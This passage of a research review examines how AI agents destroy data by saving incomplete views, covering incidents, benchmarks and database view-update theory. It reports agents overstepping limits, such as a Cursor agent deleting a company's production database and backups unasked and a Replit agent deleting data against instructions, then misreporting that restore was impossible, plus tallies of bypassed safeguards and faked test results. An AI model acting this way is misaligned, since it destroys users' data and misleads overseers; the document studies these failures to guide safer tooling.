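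If Yue is right, the agent's view was missing an instruction restricting its own behavior. A tool that protected unseen data from being overwritten wouldn't have helped, because the agent was deleting messages on purpose. A rule in the software that blocked deletion without her approval would have worked even after the instruction disappeared.

### PocketOS and the 48,000 files

Two of this year's most widely reported deletions probably weren't caused by an agent writing back an incomplete view. In one, in April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane (posting as lifeof_jer), wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single request to the company's hosting provider removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

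*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) quotes the agent's explanation: "I decided to do it on my own to 'fix' the credential mismatch". A model's later account of its reasons isn't reliable evidence, but the action itself supports this one. The agent sent an explicit request to delete storage, which no user had asked for or authorized. This was a failure of permission, and seeing every record in the database wouldn't have made the deletion acceptable.

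Reports differ on whether the company recovered all its data. Mallett writes that the company recovered its data two days later. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) write that recovery relied partly on a three-month-old backup and that some recent data was permanently lost.

ITPro reports a similar, earlier case. In July 2025, Replit's AI coding agent deleted a database although the user, Jason Lemkin, had told it not to change code without permission. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked.

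The evidence for the deletion of 48,000 files is much weaker. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The original source was a Reddit post, which the developer has since deleted. The rate of about 470 files per second suggests a bulk command rather than a series of bad edits. The agent could still have misunderstood which folder the command would affect, so the case may involve a mistaken view of the system, a failure of permission, or both.

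### Sorting the incidents by cause

The table separates cases where a program or model saved an incomplete copy from those where something else destroyed the data.

| Incident | What was incomplete or mistaken | What did the damage | Incomplete copy written back? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor placeholders | The model's view of the file | The model's edit | Yes |
| Cursor's 8 MiB limit | The editing tool's copy | The tool's save | Yes |
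| Cursor's empty files | Probably the editor's cache | Probably the editor's save | Probably |
| Antigravity | The script's copy | The script's save | Yes, if the report is accurate |
| Confluence formatting | The Markdown copy of the page | A full-page update | Yes |
| Confluence title change | The update request | The server's handling of a missing body | No |
| DataTalks.Club | The agent's belief about the state file | A delete command | No |
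| Gemini CLI | The agent's belief that a folder existed | Probably the move commands | No |
| OpenClaw | Probably the compacted conversation | Delete commands | No |
| PocketOS and Replit | Nothing established | Unauthorized deletion | No |
| 48,218 files | Unknown | Probably a bulk command | Unknown |

In the cases where an incomplete copy was written back, the model itself handled the incomplete text only in the Cursor placeholder case and the Confluence formatting cases. In the others, the gap was inside a tool, a cache or a script. A model better at noticing gaps could have avoided the placeholders, but it could not have seen that Cursor's editing tool had stopped reading at 8 MiB. At most, it could have checked the file's length afterwards.

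Asking the user for approval would have helped little in these cases, as in the settings-file example, unless the request showed every change. At PocketOS, by contrast, a request to approve deleting a production database would probably have prevented the loss.

### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, a data-security company. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press, AI-safety research and online discussions among developers. Through a series of prompts, they had Claude Opus 4.7 clean the records, pick out cases where agents caused damage and sort them into groups. Researchers then reviewed and adjusted the results by hand.

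This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of them an AI system did harm without an outside attacker. The published categories are:

| Category | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| Poor access controls, bypassed safeguards or excessive privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| of which deletion and code destruction | 65 |
| of which service and physical disruption | 30 |
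| of which silent integrity failure | 23 |
| of which financial harm | 19 |

The three main categories add up to 218, which is 30 more than 188. Some incidents may be counted twice, or the categories may draw on the wider set of 344, but the post doesn't explain the difference.

The collection can't show how many cases involved incomplete views, because Cyera sorted them mainly by their effects. A file that an agent cut short could count as a deletion. A page that silently lost its nested tasks would fit better under silent integrity failure. That group also includes invented records, faked test results and changes that undo people's work, none of which requires an incomplete view. The 65 deletions likewise include unauthorized commands along with any accidental overwrites that were publicly reported.

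Cyera found only 27 public reports between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. The company links the rise to the spread of coding agents, which seems right. But reports could also have risen because the press took more interest, or because many more people were using agents that failed at the same rate. Cyera sells protection against these risks, so it benefits if the problem looks large, though it is open about relying only on public reports.

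### Why the reports can't give a rate

None of these sources includes the number of safe edits agents made, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Cursor's users may have made millions of edits for each one reported on the forum. Counting complaints can also be misleading, as with the 8 MiB fault. In the affected versions, it apparently damaged any file above that limit that the agent changed with the built-in tools, so its frequency depended almost entirely on how often people had the agent edit files that large. One thread could represent a handful of damaged files or thousands. The Cursor employee asked other affected users to reply with their version numbers to help show how many people had the problem.

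The reports also come disproportionately from programmers. Several of these users could see which lines had changed and restore them because they used Git. Someone whose agent updates sales records or a list of allowed network addresses may have no similar way to compare versions, and may discover the loss months later without connecting it to the agent. Cursor appears often here partly because its employees confirm faults on a public forum. The company deserves credit for that, and the number of reports is not evidence that its product is less safe than others.

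Dramatic deletions attract press coverage even when the cause is unclear, which exaggerates their share of known incidents, while small, silent losses tend to go unrecorded. Halamish and Tokarev similarly expect that companies conceal or overlook many cases of exposed data and poor access control. Public incidents show that agents and their tools do write incomplete copies back. Estimating how often a given model does this requires controlled tests, in which the experimenter knows what the view left out and also counts the safe edits.

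## Do current models notice that a view is incomplete?

In the one experiment that tests this directly, the newest models reliably refrain from acting when a view contains clear evidence of a missing record. When nothing signals the gap, they act as if the view were complete. Nobody seems to have published the most relevant test, in which an agent receives a truncated or redacted copy, edits it and saves it over the original. Existing studies cover parts of that sequence: whether a model notices a gap, whether it reads more, and whether it writes anyway.

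### A second record that the search leaves out

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. In one of its tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, but two reservations are under that name. The agent has a search tool, a tool for opening a record, and one irreversible action. It should find out which reservation the user means before canceling anything.

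The researchers wrote 16 tasks of this kind and varied only what the search returned. They tested 36 older models and, in October 2026, ran selected conditions on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent took the irreversible action.

| What the search returns | Older models, average | Three newest models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
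| The first of two matches, with no sign of the second | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, but the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

The older models' main problem was that they acted even when they could tell the view was incomplete. When asked separately, most models could report the count, and most said after reading the note that other records might exist. But most of the models that knew the count still acted in at least a quarter of their runs, and most of those that understood the note acted in more than half of theirs.

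With the count, these models needed only one more search call to read the second record, but most of them opened it in fewer than half of their runs. Runs that opened it rarely ended in the irreversible action, while about three quarters of the others did. This doesn't prove that opening the record prevented the mistake, since the models may have been more careful overall in the runs where they opened it. But when the researchers raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the record rose from under 10% to over 90%, and its rate of acting on two matches fell below 5%. It still acted almost every time when only one record matched. The newest models opened the second record in every run with a count and never acted.

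The note made the newest models hold back about as often when there was only one matching record as when there were more, because it indicated only that others might exist. A count of matching records lets an agent proceed when there is only one and stop when there are more.

### Why a better model can't detect a perfectly silent gap

When there was no sign of a second record, the newest models acted almost as often as when only one existed. Zhao and colleagues prove that this must happen under certain conditions. They compare two versions of a system, one with a single matching record and one with two. If every read available to the agent returns results with the same probabilities in both versions, the agent is equally likely in both to act before asking the user its first question. If the probabilities of the results differ slightly, the probabilities of acting can differ by at most the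 total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two versions give to any set of transcripts.

A more capable model therefore can't become more cautious only when a record is missing, because any added caution also makes it hesitate when the view is complete. The researchers tested this by adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to do only what the user's words authorized. When the agent saw a count of two matches, the line reduced the older models' rate of acting from 54% to 9%. When the agent saw only the first match and no count, the line reduced the rate about as much when there was one record as when there were two.

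The proof doesn't cover every silent truncation, because many leave clues. A file may stop mid-word, or a list may have exactly 50 entries, which is weak evidence that it was cut off. An agent may also have another tool that returns the whole file or its length. In all these cases the two versions of the system differ in something the agent can read, and a better model could use that difference.

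The truncation fault that Sehgal and colleagues studied left such a clue, because every shortened result was broken JSON, a data format with strict rules about closing brackets. In one version of the experiment, the name of the faulty process was missing from every list the agent received. The agent still found the process in 15 of 15 runs by making its own tables of the busiest processes, although the median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 76. This shows that the agent kept looking until it had an answer, but doesn't establish that it recognized the truncation. An agent about to save a settings file has less reason to keep looking, because the task seems finished once the port number is right.

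### When the user's words contradict the record

The same researchers also tested cases where the user's statement contradicts a record. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete a folder and say it is empty, when the folder's record shows one item. Among the 27 older models that reliably completed the task when the folder really was empty, the models wrongly deleted the folder 28% of the time on average when the user said it was empty, and 67% when the user said nothing. The rate was apparently lower with the false statement because it gave the models a claim to check.

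Statements about other records had the opposite effect. When the user said there was only one reservation for Sophia Silva but the search returned a count of two, the 18 older models in that comparison acted more often, with the rate rising from 65% to 78%. The researchers suggest that older models check a claim against the record they are about to change, but trust claims about records they haven't opened.

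If a user mentions that the settings file lists 200 addresses, the agent can compare that number with the 50 in its view. This might help the agent notice that its copy is incomplete, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Writing to the wrong customer's account

Zhao and colleagues then tried a silent gap in a more realistic setting, tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. One of its lookup tools returns only the first customer with a given name and zip code. This is harmless in the original benchmark because no two customers share both. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 retail tasks and ran 13 older models on them.

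When the lookup returned the wrong customer, the agents changed that customer's orders or used their payment method in 23% of conversations. In most of these cases, the agent never questioned the account before making the change. The rate was no lower, at 26%, when the simulated user had instructions to give a street address if asked. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, made wrong-account changes in about one in five conversations. The agents made no such changes when the lookup returned the right customer.

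This does test writing from an incomplete view, and the newest models did much worse here than when they had a count. The researchers also had a Gemini model classify the code of 418 lookup tools, and about two in five of the general-purpose tools that limited their results gave no sign that more existed. But most of these limits were ten records or more, so two customers with the same name would usually both appear.

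The agent in this experiment changed the wrong record, but unlike in the settings-file example, its save didn't erase anything that the view had left out. A model that has learned to confirm with the user which customer they mean won't necessarily check whether its view of a file includes all the addresses.

### What agents do after a truncation marker

*TurnCost* provides evidence from ordinary coding work about whether agents read more. It analyzed 600 published runs in which two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, each worked in two harnesses, OpenHands and SWE-agent. Truncation markers appeared in only 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%), but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one.

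| Type of marker | Cases | Next action narrowed the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With advice, such as searching for a specific term | 468 | 76.9% |
| No advice | 50 | 44.0% |

Only one agent ended its run immediately after a marker with advice, and none repeated the same command. The advice probably helps, since the difference is too large to be chance even with 50 cases in the smaller group. But the two kinds of marker weren't assigned at random and may have appeared on different kinds of output. The dataset also excludes runs that reached their step limit, which could leave out agents that kept trying and failing to get the missing text.

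The analysis found truncations by searching for their markers, so these figures don't cover silent loss, where text is cut without a marker. They do suggest that agents would respond weakly to it. More than half of the agents that received a marker without advice didn't narrow their request, and an agent that receives no marker has even less reason to do so.

Narrowing a request also doesn't help with some writes. A narrower search will probably find one function in a long file, but an agent that plans to replace a list of 200 addresses needs all 200, not just the three most relevant. The analysis counts narrowing as a good response in both cases, and doesn't establish whether the agents recovered what they needed.

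Evidence on whether agents fetch every page is more discouraging. In *Agents Don't Paginate*, Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026) examined logs from a program that connects coding agents to outside services such as project trackers. Long responses were common, and 37% of responses to one type of request exceeded 8,000 tokens. After a shortened response, agents never asked for the second page and went straight to their next step. The logs come from a single product, and two outside datasets that the researchers used to check other results didn't confirm this one. Even so, the finding is a bad sign for any design that relies on the agent to request the second page.

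### The PHREEQC study

An agent can also overlook a complete result that is available. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water and writes a report that can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. They gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions, each asking for a quantity they had to compute by running the program. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the prompt, shortening it only above 100,000 characters. In another, it supplied a table of contents, and the agent could choose which lines to read.

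With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. It barely changed for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers reran all 11,007 of the agents' simulations to find out where correct answers were lost. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so they could determine whether an agent had computed the right value, whether that value had reached the agent, and whether the agent had then chosen it. The rates below are for the 137 questions with numerical answers.

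| | GPT-5.2, pasted report | GPT-5.2, table of contents | GPT-5.1, pasted report | GPT-5.1, table of contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| Saw it, if computed | 96.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 85.3% |
| Answered with it, if seen | 95.3% | 82.4% | 94.4% | 85.3% |
| All three | about 60% | about 47% | about 49% | about 40% |

The first row hardly changes, so the agents ran the chemistry about as well in both conditions. The loss came later, because they often didn't open the report. In runs with the table of contents, GPT-5.2 skipped the report 60% of the time, GPT-5.1 53% and GPT-5.4 42%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only about 10%. Most of the agents that skipped it had told PHREEQC to write selected values to a second file, and they answered from that file instead.

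The second file gave the same values with more digits, and the extra digits led to some wrong answers. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750, a wrong option. In cases where a wrong option matched the truncated value, GPT-5.2 chose it 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35. In other cases, the agent's own file held a different quantity, so the agent never saw the right value.

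Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, the researchers stopped 131 of GPT-5.2's runs just after the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report pasted in and once with a table of contents, so that only the delivery of the report differed. Accuracy was 71.2% with the pasted report and 61.8% with the table of contents. In the second, they added instructions. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was the authoritative source reduced skipping to below 2% and raised the success rate on the last step to about 99%.

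The agents in this experiment only read and answered questions, and didn't write anything back. It is still relevant because three capable models often relied on a convenient partial source when one call would have retrieved the full one, and adding a sentence that named the right source mostly fixed this. Accuracy alone is a poor measure, because GPT-5.4 skipped the report in 42% of runs with no net loss of accuracy.

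### DELEGATE-52 as a baseline for copying errors

Some of the damage in any test of incomplete views will come from ordinary miscopying. DELEGATE-52, the edit-and-undo benchmark that Laban and colleagues released in April 2026, provides a baseline for miscopying because the models had every document in full.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per spending category, then, in a new session, merges the files back in date order. Each field has its own program that compares the result with the original and scores it from 0 to 1, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as the order of ingredients in a recipe.

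| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The 25% corruption figure for the best models is the average loss across the first three rows of the last column. The second column is a better guide for an agent that edits a file once. It shows a loss of about 3% to 6% after a model makes an edit and then reverses it. Scores were lower for longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% for those of about 10,000.

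Tools for reading and writing files and running code didn't help the four models tested with them, and GPT-5.4's score fell to 68.3%. This result is less surprising because the researchers had designed the tasks so that a short program couldn't complete them. A short program can, however, change one port number perfectly.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later cautioned against reading too much into these results. It describes the benchmark as a stress test, reports 19–34% degradation for strong models, and notes that Python documents lost less than 1% on average. It also points out that the harness was simple and that production systems can add checks. These points are fair, but they don't contradict the original findings.

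Microsoft's note adds no scores for newer models. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models probably score higher than models did last spring. A test of incomplete views should therefore include a baseline in which the same models do the same task with the full file.

### Noticing a mistake afterwards, and mentioning it

An agent that misses a gap before writing might still catch the damage later. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help. In 172 of those cases, they showed no visible sign of having recognized the error.

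On desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors on a separate set of web tasks, so its figure isn't directly comparable. Recovery typically took two or three steps.

These rates probably overstate how often an agent would repair a bad write from an incomplete view. In the paper's main example, an agent types an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of a form, and notices on the next step because the page looks wrong. But when an agent replaces the full data with a truncated copy, reading it back with the same tool may return exactly what the agent expects. Even an agent that realizes its mistake may be unable to undo it, because it never had the missing addresses.

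A model that notices a problem must also tell the user. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 13 of the older models by making the action reversible. Models that had been holding back then acted more often. Acting first is reasonable if the agent then tells the user about the second record, but 11 of the 12 models that acted told the user in at most half of those runs.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies gives an agent an incomplete copy of something and then measures what is lost when the agent saves it. There is even less evidence about redaction. *SlotGuard* (2026) warns that agents may mistake placeholders for missing values or copy them into commands and settings. Cursor users have seen agents copy placeholders in this way. Neither source reports how often these errors happen.

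The settings file with 202 values would make a good test. The agent's task would always be to change the port number, and the experimenter would vary the view:

| View of the file | What the comparison would reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | How much the model miscopies or refuses anyway |
| First 50 addresses, no marker | Response to silent loss |
| First 50 addresses and "output truncated" | Whether a bare marker is enough |
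| First 50 of 200 addresses, with directions to the next page | Whether a count and advice help |
| All addresses, password masked | Whether the model writes the mask back |
| A summary made by compaction | Whether the model rereads the file before writing |

Each view would need two versions of the task, one where the agent can only replace the whole file and one where it can also update a single setting. The second would test whether the agent chooses the safer tool. The experimenter should also vary whether another call can return the missing content. If the agent can't get that content and can only replace the whole file, it should stop and ask.

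The main measure would be how many of the 201 values that should stay the same survive the save. The experimenter would also record whether the missing text reached the agent before the write and whether the agent told the user about the gap. Asking a model whether its view is complete could alert it to the gap, so the experimenter would ask only in a separate copy of the run. The test must also count successful edits, because otherwise a model that refused every task would get a perfect score.

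Logs need to include the full length of each tool result and what the harness removed. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on tool output in 12 coding tasks, but its logs kept only the first 2,000 characters of each result. Nobody could tell afterwards whether the lower limit had ever removed anything, and the paper treats the comparison as inconclusive.

Compaction would need to be tested in several harnesses because they preserve different information. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can keep notes in Codex across context windows, so the details of earlier work aren't repeatedly compressed. A model might reread the file in one harness and rely on its notes in another.

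The test would also need many runs. Zhao and colleagues used 80 per model in each condition. If a model made no destructive writes in 80 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3.7% (at 95% confidence), or about 37 damaged files per thousand edits of this kind.

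## When can a write based on a partial view be safe?

A write based on a partial view is safe if it replaces only what the view included, or if the software that saves it fills in what the view left out. Database researchers worked out most of the reasoning in the 1980s, and it applies to agents with little change.

### The view-update problem

In a database, a view is a stored query that shows a user part of the data, such as a list of employees without their salaries. Writing through a view is harder than reading through it, because the system has to turn a change to the view into a change to the whole database, and several different database changes may produce the view the user wants. Researchers call this choice the view-update problem.

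Bancilhon and Spyratos set two conditions in *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (1981). After the write, the view must match what the user asked for. If the user's update doesn't change the view, the database must not change either. In one of their examples, a view lists departments and their managers, and a user's request to replace a manager happens to leave the view unchanged. The first condition would still let the system hire one more employee in every department, because the view doesn't list employees, but the second condition forbids it.

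For updates that do change something, they introduce the complement of a view, which is any second view that, combined with the first, contains enough to reconstruct the whole database. The system should make the user's change while holding the complement constant. The idea, as *Re-looking at the View Update Problem* (2022) explains it, is that an update shouldn't change information that the view doesn't show.

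In the settings-file example, the complement is the password and the 150 addresses that the agent's view left out. The correct edit is the only version of the file with port 9090, the same 50 visible addresses and an unchanged complement.

A view can have several complements, and the choice between them is a matter of policy. Bancilhon and Spyratos illustrate this with a product database that holds costs, prices and profits. Suppose a product costs $100 and sells for $150, and a user whose view contains only costs reduces this one by 10%. The database could then end up in any of these states:

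| Held constant | Cost | Price | Profit | Profit as a share of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $90 | $150 | $60 | 66.7% |
| Profit | $90 | $140 | $50 | 55.6% |
| Profit rate | $90 | $135 | $45 | 50% |

The user's view contains no basis for choosing one row over another. An agent faces the same problem when it changes a setting that hidden settings depend on, so somebody has to decide in advance which hidden settings stay fixed.

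Holding a complement constant also makes some updates impossible. Suppose a view shows each employee's manager, and the system holds constant the table of who works in which department. The system should then refuse a request to replace one employee with another, because the new employee would need a row in that table.

Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that holding some complement constant is the only method that works, provided users can combine any two permitted updates and can always undo an update. Keller (1987), in *Comment on Bancilhon and Spyratos' "Update semantics and relational views"*, replied that other reasonable methods exist if users don't need to be able to undo every update. That objection is fair for databases in general, but the undo requirement seems worth keeping for an agent editing a settings file, since a user who asks to change the port back to 8080 expects to get the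 original file.

### Two laws for reading and saving

In *Combinators for Bi-Directional Tree Transformations* (2007), Foster, Greenwald and colleagues turned these ideas into rules for programs that convert data between formats. They were building software to synchronize data such as bookmarks between web browsers. They call a matched pair of reading and saving functions a lens.

Let *c* be the complete stored state and *a* a view, which may have been edited. The lens consists of:

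- get(*c*), which produces the view of *c*
- put(*a*, *c*), which saves the view *a* into the old state *c* and produces the new stored state

The save function receives the old state as well as the view, so it can copy whatever the view lacks from the old state. In the paper's example, an address book holds phone numbers and web addresses for Pat and Chris, but the view has only the phone numbers. Someone changes Pat's number, removes Chris and adds Jo. The save updates Pat's number and keeps Pat's web address. Jo has no web address in the old state, so the save fills in a default.

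A well-behaved lens obeys two laws:

- **GetPut:** put(get(*c*), *c*) = *c*. Saving an unchanged view leaves the stored state unchanged.
- **PutGet:** get(put(*a*, *c*)) = *a*. Reading after a save returns what the writer saved.

A lens can satisfy either law while breaking the other. Suppose the stored state is a name and a number, and the view has only the name. A save that writes the name and resets the number to 0 satisfies PutGet, because the next read returns the saved name, but it breaks GetPut, because saving without any edit can change the number. Now suppose the stored state is only a name, and the view adds a number that is always 0. If a user changes the number to 1 and the save discards that edit, the next read returns 0, which breaks PutGet. GetPut still holds, because saving without any edit leaves the stored name unchanged.

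### Why full replacement needs a lossless view

In the notation above, a save is a full replacement when put(*a*, *c*) is the same for every *c*. Foster and colleagues call a lens with this property oblivious.

Suppose two different states, *c*₁ and *c*₂, produce the same view *a*. In the settings-file example, *c*₁ could be the real file with 200 addresses, and *c*₂ a file with the same port and password but only the first 50 addresses.

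1. GetPut requires that saving *a* into *c*₁ gives *c*₁ back, so put(*a*, *c*₁) = *c*₁.
2. It also requires that saving *a* into *c*₂ gives *c*₂ back, so put(*a*, *c*₂) = *c*₂.
3. A full replacement ignores the old state, so put(*a*, *c*₁) = put(*a*, *c*₂).
4. It follows that *c*₁ = *c*₂, which contradicts the assumption that they were different.

A full replacement can therefore obey GetPut only if no two states share a view, so the view must be lossless. Foster and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that an oblivious lens must match states and views one to one.

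An agent with a lossy view can't compute put(*a*, *c*) itself, however intelligent it is, because it doesn't have *c*. The software that holds the complete file has to do that computation.

The proof assumes that the save always goes through. A tool can also obey the laws by refusing to save, because they apply only to saves that produce a result. Cursor fixed its 8 MiB fault this way, by making the editing tools return an error for larger files. Refusal has a limit, because, as Foster and colleagues point out, a lens that never saves anything obeys both laws.

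The laws also explain why rereading the settings file doesn't reveal the damage. The tool returns exactly what the agent submitted, so this check shows that PutGet holds but doesn't test the law that the save breaks.

### A save with no edits

GetPut suggests a practical test for any pair of reading and writing tools. A developer can run it in a few minutes, without a language model:

1. Make a test file that exceeds the tools' length limits and contains a fake password.
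2. Read the file through the agent's tool and save the result straight back.
3. Compare the stored file before and after, using a program that reads the disk directly.

With the tools in the settings-file example, 151 values would differ. The test would also have exposed Cursor's 8 MiB fault, but only if the test file were larger than that. The file's contents matter too, because a file with 40 addresses and no password would have passed.

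A tool can pass this test and still lose data. One that skips the save when the view is unchanged, and otherwise does a full replacement, obeys GetPut. It also obeys PutGet as long as the submitted version fits within the view's limits. But it would destroy 151 values on the first real edit. A second test catches this by changing the port to 9090 and saving, then changing it back to 8080, saving again and comparing the file with the original.

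This second test checks a consequence of PutPut, an optional third law under which two saves in a row have the same effect as the last one alone. If a tool obeys both PutPut and GetPut, saving the original view after a change restores the original state.

Some failures of the second test are harmless. Foster and colleagues describe a lens that adds 1 to a hidden version number whenever the text changes. Changing the text and then changing it back correctly raises the number by 2. Their address-book lens also fails the test, because removing Chris and then adding Chris again loses Chris's web address. That seems reasonable, since removing a person ought to remove their web address. But the lens compares only the old and new views and has no record of the edits, so renaming Pat to Patricia would look the same as removing Pat and adding Patricia. Pat's web address would be lost too.

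Truncated lists cause problems even for a carefully designed save. Suppose an agent sees the first 50 of 200 addresses in a file, deletes one, and submits the other 49. If the save keeps the 150 hidden addresses, the next read returns 50 addresses again, including one the agent has never seen, which breaks PutGet. The next read can return exactly 49 addresses only if the save deletes the hidden ones. A command such as "remove this address" avoids this conflict because it specifies only the change, not the whole resulting list.

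### Two states that look the same

The lens laws concern the save function, while *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) concerns the agent's decision. In the paper's main example, an agent sends a request that changes something on a server, such as a payment, and the request times out. Either the server completed the request and its reply got lost, or the request had no effect. Resending it could pay the bill twice in the first case, and not resending it would leave the bill unpaid in the second.

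Wang calls this operational ambiguity. Let *h* and *h′* be two possible histories of the system, Γ(*h*) what the agent observes after *h*, and *A*(*h*) the set of next actions that would be safe and consistent with the task after *h*. The situation is operationally ambiguous when both of these hold:

- Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h′*), so the agent observes the same thing in both cases
- *A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h′*) = ∅, so no action is right in both cases

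Better reasoning can't guarantee the right choice here. Suppose the agent picks a suitable action for *h* with probability *x* and a suitable action for *h′* with probability *y*. Its observation is the same in both cases, so these probabilities don't depend on which history is real. No action is suitable for both, so *x* + *y* can't exceed 1, and an agent that is always right in one case is always wrong in the other. A stronger model may guess better which case is more likely, which could help a lot in practice.

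Zhao and colleagues prove that when gaps are silent, an agent can't become more cautious only when a record is missing. Wang's second condition is useful because two cases that look identical to the agent do no harm if some action is right in both.

Suppose the agent in the settings-file example has only a full-replacement tool, and its view stops at 50 addresses without any sign of more. If the file really holds 50 and the password is not masked, saving the edited copy completes the task. If the file holds 200, saving deletes 150 of them. Stopping to ask the user is safe in both cases, but whether it is acceptable depends on the task. A user who is happy to answer questions can resolve the ambiguity, though many of the questions will turn out to be needless. If the agent runs overnight with nobody to ask, stopping means the port doesn't get changed.

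Wang, who also tested such interfaces on three models, describes two ways to reduce the ambiguity:

| Remedy | After a timeout | In the settings-file example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the two cases different observations | Let the agent look up whether the request went through | Add "50 of 200 addresses shown" |
| Make one action safe in both cases | Make a repeated request have no further effect | Provide a command that changes only the port |

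Making the write itself safe is the more reliable remedy where possible, because it works even if nobody has noticed that the view is incomplete. It doesn't suit every task, though. An agent that has to remove the addresses of former customers needs to read all 200, whichever command it uses to write.

Even if a tool offers neither remedy, the agent may have another tool that does. If it can run a command that counts the lines in the file, it can check with one call whether it has seen the whole file.

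### Recording where information is complete

An agent that treats 50 visible addresses as the whole list is making the closed-world assumption. *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* (Etzioni, Golden and Weld, 1997) defines closed-world inference as concluding that a statement is false because it is absent from a knowledge base or can't be derived from it. Under the opposite, open-world assumption, anything absent is unknown. This is safer, but an agent that relies on it alone can never conclude that it has found every file in a folder.

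The same three researchers had built an agent that used a mixture of both. *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (Golden, Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes this "softbot", or software robot, which carried out tasks on the Unix operating system. It had no language model and worked by searching for sequences of commands. It kept one database of facts and another of "local closed-world information", which recorded where those facts were complete.

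For example, the Unix command `ls -a` lists every file in a folder. After running it on a folder called /tex, the softbot recorded the names of the files and also recorded that it had them all. To decide later whether some statement was true, it followed these steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, return the stored answer, true or false.
2. If it isn't, check whether the facts on that subject are complete.
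3. If they are complete, the statement is false. If not, it is unknown.

The softbot's knowledge could also become incomplete. If it knew the length of every file in /tex and then compressed one, it no longer knew that file's length. Moving a new file into the folder had the same effect until the softbot measured it. Moving a file out left its knowledge complete, because it still knew the lengths of the remaining files.

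*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to free up disk space and deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni propose a "dont-disturb" rule that forbids deleting any file without a backup, even if the agent can't carry out the user's order otherwise. Their method assumes that the agent has complete information, and they call weakening that assumption one of the most important open problems.

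Local closed-world information, which records the parts of a system an agent has seen completely, would help determine part of when a write is safe. Suppose an agent has to delete /tex, and its listing contains 50 files, all backed up. Under the closed-world assumption, the agent would conclude that no file lacks a backup and go ahead with the deletion. An agent that tracks completeness would first check whether the listing was complete. If it has no record of that, it doesn't know whether any file lacks a backup and should look further. The delete command gives no protection, because it also removes files the agent has never listed.

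Golden and colleagues note that after deleting every file in /tex, an agent has complete information about the folder, whatever it knew before. A full replacement has the same effect. Once the agent saves its 50 addresses over the original 200, its view of the list is complete because the other 150 no longer exist.

The researchers' own aim was efficiency. Without a record of completeness, the softbot kept checking places that it had already searched. They gave it two sets of file-handling problems, with and without the record:

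| Problems | Record of completeness | Steps executed | Time (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | Yes | 55 | 109 |
| 22, of which 13 solvable | No | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all solvable | Yes | 55 | 94 |
| 14, all solvable | No | 140 | 160 |

The softbot with the record solved every solvable problem, while the other version ran out of time on several. This suggests that tracking completeness needn't slow an agent down, since the agent can stop looking once it has everything. The experiment didn't measure destructive mistakes, so it is no evidence that the record prevents them.

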